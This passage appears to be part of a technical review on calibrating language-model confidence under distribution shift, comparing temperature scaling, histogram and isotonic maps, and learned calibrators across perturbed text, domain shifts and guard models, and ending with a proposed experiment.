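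Machine translation could produce perturbed text in other languages, but a model may be underconfident in one language and overconfident in another. On Khan and Misri's test items in 12 languages, Laya, which was trained mainly on English, was 22 points underconfident in Japanese and 15 points overconfident in Arabic. These figures are rough because there were only about 27 items per language, but if they are even roughly right, no single temperature suits both languages.

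Facts that change over time are the hardest case, because the answer changes while the question stays the same. Suppose a model names office-holders with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. If a fifth of the posts change hands, its accuracy falls to 76% while its confidence stays at 95%, and no edit to the old questions would have revealed this. Drift over time can greatly harm calibration. Khan and Misri cite a 2026 paper by Santillana in which the ECE of a perimeter-triage model rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data drifted.

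### A map fitted on upper-case text

Khan and Misri perturbed four of their datasets in six ways: adding typos at two rates, converting the text to upper case, converting it to lower case without punctuation, cutting each text in half, and removing its emotional tone. Upper case did the most harm, lowering Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50%.

They corrected its confidence with a histogram map, which groups answers by raw confidence and replaces each answer's raw confidence with the accuracy of its group. They fitted one map on the clean text and another on the upper-case text. They ran the same test on Maya-v1, their fine-tuned version of Laya. The table gives ECE, again averaged over question formats.

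| Model | Clean text, no correction | Upper case, no correction | Upper case, clean-text map | Upper case, upper-case map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Maya-v1 | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 |

For Laya, the clean-text map gave 63% of the improvement that the upper-case map did. Laya was already badly calibrated on clean text, so much of that improvement probably came from removing errors unrelated to capital letters. Maya-v1 was much better calibrated to begin with, and for it the clean-text map gave only 38% of the improvement. A developer with a well-calibrated model may therefore have more to gain from perturbed data.

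The upper-case map was fitted on labelled examples of exactly the change it was tested on, so its result shows what is possible when a developer guesses the drift correctly. Khan and Misri don't report how that map did on clean text, typos or any other shift. None of the other five papers on language models discussed here reports such a test for a map fitted on perturbed text either. We therefore don't know how much the upper-case map would worsen calibration while users still write normally.

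The data are also synthetic. A language model wrote every item to fit a given label, then relabelled the items without seeing the original labels. Khan and Misri dropped items whose two labels differed. A second language model agreed with 94–99% of the remaining labels, depending on the dataset. Khan and Misri also applied the clean-text map to upper-case copies of the items they had used to fit it, which gave it an advantage. New upper-case messages from real customers could well give worse results.

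### Typos and misleading sentences

Delaunay compared two kinds of difficulty, typos and misleading sentence pairs. The ordinary pairs came from e-SNLI, a standard set for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The misleading pairs came from HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" use nearly the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

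Tev1-0.8B made the mistakes that HANS is designed to induce. Its ECE was 0.037 on e-SNLI and 0.213 on HANS, and it was overconfident at every confidence level. Misspelling a fifth of the content words in e-SNLI changed 17% of its answers but raised ECE by only 0.030 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.09). Adding neutral distractors or removing capitals and punctuation changed ECE by less than 0.05 for every model on every dataset.

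ECE on the misspelled e-SNLI pairs was about 0.067, so average confidence was at most 7 points too high, compared with 21 points on HANS. A map fitted on the typos would therefore have removed perhaps a third of the error on HANS. A higher temperature would have removed most of it, since fitting the temperature on HANS itself lowered ECE to 0.042, but the misspelled pairs provided no evidence that the temperature had to be that high.

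With better models, the contrast fades.

| Model | ECE on e-SNLI | ECE on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.037 | 0.213 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.024 | 0.087 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Clef-27B | 0.049 | 0.032 |

Delaunay concludes that misleading structure harms calibration more than surface changes do at every model size. The table doesn't support this for Tev1-4B, whose ECE was practically the same on both datasets, or for Clef-27B, whose ECE was lower on HANS. The claim clearly holds for the smallest model and holds to some extent for Nimble-9B.

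When Delaunay misspelled words in HANS, Tev1-0.8B became worse calibrated on the version with three options, but its ECE fell slightly, by 0.014, on the yes-or-no version. The interval around that figure is wide, though Delaunay plausibly suggests that misspelled words no longer match, which leaves fewer shared words to mislead the model. A developer therefore can't assume that adding noise to a text always makes it harder for a model to stay calibrated.

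### Fitting on one real shift and using the map on another

A developer could also prepare with real data from another domain. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using BERT, a small language model of the time, trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They took five other question sets, based on news articles, web pages and other sources. They used one as the known outside domain, for preparation, and another as the unknown domain, which appeared only in testing, and averaged the results over all 20 pairs.

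The same raw confidence from BERT corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. At 60% confidence, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so no calibration map that takes only the confidence as input could correct both errors.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a small second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right. It used BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They tested the system on an even mix of questions from SQuAD and the unknown domain, and measured how many it could answer while staying 80% accurate.

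| Source of confidence | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% |
| BERT's own probability, after training on the outside domain as well | 51.8% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD and the outside domain | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% |

The outside domain helped even though it differed from the test domain, but it added only 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from having a calibrator at all. Passage length mattered a lot, and without it the system answered only 51.7% of questions. Passages differ in length between domains, so the calibrator probably used length partly to tell which domain a question came from.

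The choice of domain also mattered. The gains were larger when the two outside domains were alike, as with two sets of questions about web snippets. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. This fits the worry about typos, that data from one shift prepare a model best for shifts that cause similar errors. However, the test measured how well the system ranked its answers, which a single temperature would hardly change, so it provides little evidence about temperature scaling.

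Later studies fitted simpler maps on one dataset and applied them to another. Zollo and colleagues fitted isotonic regression without labels. They asked each model every question twice and used agreement between the two answers in place of correctness. When the fitting and test data came from the same dataset, this lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.102 to 0.045 on maths and from 0.293 to 0.094 on science and general knowledge. The table shows the results when the data came from different datasets.

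| Shift between fitting and test data | Token probability, no correction | Token probability, isotonic map | Score learned from the model's hidden layers, isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| One maths dataset to another | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| One question set to another | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The map for token probabilities still helped across languages and question sets, but in maths it did worse than no correction. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. A score learned from the hidden layers did better in all three cases. This score gives the map more information than a probability does, much as density-aware calibration does for images.

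For guard models, which judge whether a message to or from a chatbot is safe, a temperature fitted on one dataset can do little to improve calibration on others. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many safe ones with dangerous-sounding words. The average ECE of six guards fell from 15.6% to about 11% on XSTest, but on six other sets of user prompts it went from 22.0% to 22.1%. The temperatures helped more on chatbots' replies than on those six sets, lowering the average ECE of nine guards from 21.3% to 19.8%. On another dataset, WildGuardMix, a temperature fitted on 100 examples from that dataset worked better than the one from XSTest.

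Temperature scaling can't fully correct some of these calibration errors. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1%, and the new temperature lowered it only to 66.7%. If the guard was overconfident throughout, it misclassified at least 68% of the prompts. With two possible answers, confidence can't fall below 50%, so even an extremely high temperature would leave the guard's average confidence at least 18 points above its accuracy.

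Liu and colleagues also tried a simple synthetic input, a blank message. In a method called contextual calibration, which requires no labels, the developer records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" that the guard assigns to a blank message, then divides later probabilities by these figures. This lowered the average ECE on user prompts for five of the six guards, usually only slightly. But WildGuard gave a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction shifted its predictions strongly towards "unsafe", and its ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

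Khan and Misri found a similar limit with Laya. When they fitted a temperature for each question format on six of their seven datasets and applied these temperatures to the remaining one, ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099. It fell to 0.073 when the fit included items from all seven datasets. The temperatures made calibration worse on the items in 12 languages and on those about urgency.

### Changing the confidences instead of the text

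If a calibration map only needs to learn how confidence relates to accuracy, a developer could alter confidence and accuracy directly instead of perturbing the text. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (October 2026), Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal did this for models that receive a few labelled examples in the prompt. The model predicts each example's label before seeing it. A small network called CalibFormer then takes the record of confidences and mistakes and outputs a corrected confidence for the new question.

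CalibFormer was trained on altered records from three language models and ten tasks. One alteration divided the logits in a record by a random temperature, which changes how confident the model appears. The other replaced the true labels with labels drawn from the model's own temperature-scaled probabilities.

Suppose the model gives A 90% and B 10%. If the new label is drawn from those same probabilities, it is A 90% of the time and the model is perfectly calibrated. At a temperature of 4, the probability of drawing A falls to 63%, but the model's confidence stays at 90%, so it is 27 points overconfident on the new labels. Typos and distractors don't give that much control over the amount of miscalibration. The procedure also imitates a changed fact more closely than any edit to the text does, because it changes the answer and leaves the input alone, though it picks the changed answers by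 chance.

CalibFormer did well on four other language models and eight other tasks. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, it lowered the average ECE of Phi-4-mini from 25.7% to 7.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5% on four of the tasks. Fitting a temperature on the examples in the prompt gave at best 9.1% for Phi-4-mini and 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The altered records contributed little to this. In a separate comparison, average ECE was 5.41% with them and 5.72% without. Halving the real training data raised ECE slightly more, to 5.83%. Most of the small benefit came from Qwen3.5-9B, which was already fairly well calibrated. The altered records therefore seem mainly to have taught CalibFormer when to leave confidence alone, which is what fitting on noisy images has the most trouble with. However, Dhar and colleagues rely on labelled examples from the new task,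 which a developer preparing for unknown drift won't have.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would be to fit calibration maps on several kinds of perturbed text and apply them to both clean text and naturally shifted text. This would need no new methods, and most of the labelled data already exist.

1. Choose a few language models of different sizes whose logits are available, and a set of about 2,000 labelled multiple-choice questions.
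2. Perturb the questions in several ways, such as typos, upper case, truncation, paraphrase, distractors and noisy retrieved passages. Set the strength of each so that it lowers accuracy by the same amount, say 5 and then 10 points. Otherwise a stronger perturbation could look like a better kind.
3. Have people check a sample of the edited questions, and discard any kind of edit that often changes the right answer.
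4. Fit a temperature and an isotonic regression on each kind of perturbed text, mixed with clean text, and do the same for the comparisons in the table below.
5. Test every map on new clean questions, on a perturbation left out of the fit, and on natural shifts: another topic, another language, harder questions and questions from a later year.

| Map for comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Fitted on clean text | Shows what a developer gets without preparing |
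| Clean temperature multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 or 2 | Shows whether lower confidence alone explains a gain |
| Fitted on clean text and one real outside topic | Shows whether real data beat synthetic data |
| Fitted on 100 labelled questions from the shift itself | Gives a practical target |

The test sets would have to be large. Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that chance alone can give it an ECE of about 0.05 on 681 questions and 0.20 on 25. Several thousand questions per shift would be safer. Researchers should also report the Brier score and log loss, and score each shift separately. They could then compare how much the preparation worsens results on clean text with how much it improves them on each shift, and work out what share of traffic would have to be drifted for it to help overall.

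The multiplied temperatures are the most important comparison. If they do as well on natural shifts as the maps fitted on perturbed text, developers can skip the perturbations and just choose how much to soften. If the perturbed-text maps do better on topics and languages that none of the edits imitate, that would be good evidence that the maps capture something general about how language models fail.

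Questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained are a useful control. Perturbing old questions does not show which facts will change, so any improvement in calibration on the changed questions would have to come from lower confidence in general.
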